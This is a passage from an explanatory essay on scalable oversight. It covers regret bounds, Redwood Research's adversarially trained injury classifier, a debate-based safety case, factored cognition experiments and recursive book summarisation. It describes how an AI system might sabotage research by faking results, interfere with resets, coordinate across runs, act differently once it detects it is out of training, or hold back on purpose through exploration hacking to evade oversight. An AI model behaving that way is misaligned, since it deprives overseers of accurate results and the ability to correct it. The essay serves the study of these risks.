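Suppose the worst decision costs £1,000, retraining takes effect after ten decisions, and the constant in the bound is 1. Over a million decisions, the shortfall is at most £10 million, or £10 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most £100 million, or £1 per decision. The model keeps making mistakes when conditions change, but it learns from them and the average cost falls. If one decision could cost £1 billion, the bound would be too large to be reassuring.

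Mathematicians can prove such a bound for simple learning problems in which the loss has a single bowl-shaped valley. Neural networks do not meet that condition, but Christiano expected something similar to hold for them, and said that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

The argument also assumes a perfect objective, and amplification does not supply one. If the overseer believes something false about buses, retraining on her answers will teach the model the same falsehood again. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest a bound that allows for this:

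ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ε′ is the share of cases that the system still gets wrong after successful training. If ε′ is 1 percent in the example above, the second term is £10 million after a million decisions, the same as the first. After 100 million decisions, the first term is £100 million and the second is £1 billion. Errors caused by changing conditions cost less per decision over time, but errors built into the standard, including HCH's own mistakes, cost £10 per decision for as long as the system runs.

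Low stakes do not make a system safe in every sense. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. People could still lose control if they did not understand the steps, because the situation could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces".

In an earlier exchange with Christiano, a commenter argued that the value of a large task is often not the sum of its parts. One wrong character can crash an otherwise perfect program. Voting on each small decision would not help if a faulty belief affected many of them at once.

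For dangerous situations, Christiano proposed seeking a model that never makes a mistake people cannot recover from. Such a model could leave a wide safety margin by avoiding any action that might be irreversibly destructive, even if some of those actions would have been harmless. The commenter doubted that this would work for a large undertaking such as preventing nuclear war, because avoiding disaster is part of all the reasoning in such a task.

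### Trying for very high reliability

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a system that would never make one kind of mistake. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. The researchers treated any new injury in that sentence as a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, scored each sentence for injuries, and the system kept generating new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

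Contractors looked for the classifier's weaknesses by writing passages in which someone was injured but which the classifier would accept. They could watch its score change as they edited. GPT-3 then paraphrased known examples, people checked the paraphrases the classifier accepted, and the researchers trained the classifier on the results.

Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, called the outcome "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The filter did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories, and the classifier got better at resisting the types of attack used in training. But the extra training did not measurably improve its reliability on ordinary text, and Ziegler thought other attacks would probably still work.

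The experiment measured harmful outputs regardless of their cause, which suits a high-stakes setting. Ziegler compared the experiment's two measurements to two strategies that a deceptive model might use. The model could wait for a clear sign that it was no longer in training, or it could fail at random so rarely that testers would probably miss it. But a classifier that did not recognise an oddly worded injury would produce the same results, so the design could not separate malign failures from benign ones.

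### Making error tolerance a premise

Since nobody can yet guarantee such reliability, developers might choose a setting that can tolerate some errors and argue for that choice openly. Buhl and colleagues do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company, where the main danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

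The system runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer, and after about 12 hours it returns something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues leave out questions that involve value judgements, so the council's choice between cost and passengers would not qualify.

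The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

In claims 2 and 3, an error is any incorrect answer, whatever the system was trying to do. Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell where the training signal fails or what those failures would cause, so for claim 4 they assume that each error has the worst possible effect, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it.

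Under that assumption, developers can estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a paper and show that the system is very unlikely to take that many, without deciding which mistakes are honest. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and each of the system's 1,000 actions in a run has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being bad. The average run then contains one bad action, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million.

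The calculation changes if bad actions occur together. If they always come in groups of ten, the average can still be one per run, but about one run in ten contains a group. Buhl and colleagues recognise a similar danger between runs. Their argument works only if the runs cannot coordinate, so they reset the data centre, and they warn that a system might interfere with the reset. They also worry about papers that subtly mislead without containing a false statement.

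The argument fails in high-stakes settings. Claim 4 is false there by definition, and claim 3 fails because one mistake may do its damage before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing and correcting possible actions before the system takes them. They also find it plausible that people make fewer errors about more severe matters, so the remaining mistakes would be minor. They say they are far from confident in these ideas and that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

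*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety case research in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to prevent harm, whereas AI researchers have mostly used one to justify a finished system. This matters for benign failures because engineers could learn about a replaced valve by studying the power station from the start, while debate among people who had never heard of the valve would not help. Buhl and colleagues include training and monitoring after deployment, but their sketch starts with a system that someone has already decided to use.

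### Early experiments on divided work

An error limit is useful only if developers can measure how often divided work goes wrong. In the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, where a program stood in for the overseer, small errors carried over from one level to the next. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it copied. The amplified system was also slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level before, because it needed several correct replies from the model to give one correct answer.

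The researchers had simplified the problem in ways that kept such errors under control. When the program requested a basic fact, it received the true answer instead of the model's prediction. If replies were inconsistent, it could return a question mark. The tasks started small, and the researchers made them harder only when the model predicted at least 85 percent of its training answers correctly. They also chose the questions so that every sub-question would appear reasonably often in training.

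Since every question had a known answer, the researchers would have noticed any drop in the model's accuracy, including one with a malign cause, but they could not have identified the cause. The program that divided the questions had no aims of its own, and the results measured how often the model was wrong, not whether its mistakes served some purpose.

EleutherAI's *factored cognition* reports a similar loss of accuracy in an experiment where GPT-3 had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, either directly or one step at a time.

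| Levels of nesting | Correct when answering directly | Correct when working in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Dividing the work helped at every depth, and the relative advantage grew from about fourfold to nearly elevenfold. But the divided method still got more than 80% of the deepest problems wrong, because a mistake in any step makes the final answer wrong. As in the 2018 experiments, these figures show how many answers were wrong but not what caused the errors. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

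### Ought's tests with people

Ought ran its experiments with people, and by October 2019 more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week. By then, Ought had switched from asking people to divide a task and produce the answer to asking them to divide the job of checking an expert's answer. It was also testing whether language models could divide questions automatically, with 30 percent accuracy on a set of complex questions.

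Ought's project overview, *Factored Cognition*, lists a January 2020 technical report on arguments about film reviews. The researchers wrote short arguments for claims about a review and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants could identify some invalid arguments because a step looked implausible, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

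This design came closer to testing for malign failure than the designs that used arithmetic and toy problems. Some of the arguments supported false claims, as a deceptive system's arguments would, and participants had to detect them. But a sincere person who misread the review might write the same argument, so the experiment could show whether people caught false arguments but not why someone had made them.

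A reader of the January report asked whether it was the last, since the results seemed inconclusive. The next item on Ought's list is a September 2022 tutorial on writing programs that combine calls to language models. The mixed results are also weak evidence against amplification. Another commenter said Ought tended to choose hard tasks whose success would support a case for safety, rather than design experiments whose failure would show that amplification can't work.

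### Summarising books

The following year, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a larger task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were far too long for the model to read at once. A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book.

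Wu and colleagues trained the model through both imitation and approval. It first learned to copy summaries people had written, then to produce the kind people preferred when they compared pairs of its own summaries. At higher levels, these people read only the summaries from the level below. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting each judgement would cost more than 50 times as much if people had to read the book first.

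The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, which it could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 percent scored 5. People's summaries sometimes received the same scores but were significantly better on average.

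Summaries of whole books scored much lower than any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating up the tree of summaries. Training on the full tree did not help much. Models trained only on the first few passages of each book and one summary of them did about as well, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Dividing a book into passages can itself cause honest errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Nobody reading the summary at the next level would have had reason to doubt it. The same method can miss a clue that seems trivial until the last chapter of a mystery, or a resentment that builds through details too small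 for any one summary to mention.

The final raters had read the books, so they could notice false or missing events. They would probably have given a lower score to a model that left out a character's crime, whether it hid the crime deliberately or overlooked it. But the people who gave feedback during training judged each summary against the text the model had been given, so they would have seen nothing wrong if the crime was already missing from that text.

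The tree did let a person who doubted a statement trace it down through the summaries to the original passage. Tracing many errors this way might show whether they followed a pattern, but Wu and colleagues offered the method as a way to fix mistakes and did not use it to look for hidden aims.

### Newer work and what it can detect

In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained several weak models on material that people could label, combined their predictions one word fragment at a time, and used the result to train a stronger model. The stronger model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. This resembles amplification because weak supervisors together teach a more capable model, but the weak models do not divide questions among themselves, so the method doesn't test whether a tree of sub-questions keeps its errors small. Better performance on a dataset also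 doesn't show what the stronger model is trying to do.

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues described the practical evidence for debate as limited. Experiments with people and with language models had found that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack. Researchers had not yet found the same benefit when the information gap was small or absent, which is closer to judging a system that is cleverer rather than better informed. Most experiments had also used one dataset and simple debates with little recursion, so they could not show how errors build up in a deep tree.

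A debate in which one side defends a false answer tests whether a judge can resist a competent case for the wrong conclusion, but not whether a model hides an aim of its own during training. Buhl and colleagues are particularly concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. From outside, such a model may look like one that has not learned to argue well.

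They suggest building models that deliberately hold back in debate and using them to test possible countermeasures. The researchers would already know which models were holding back, so they could check whether an oversight method distinguishes those models from ones that are merely bad at debate.
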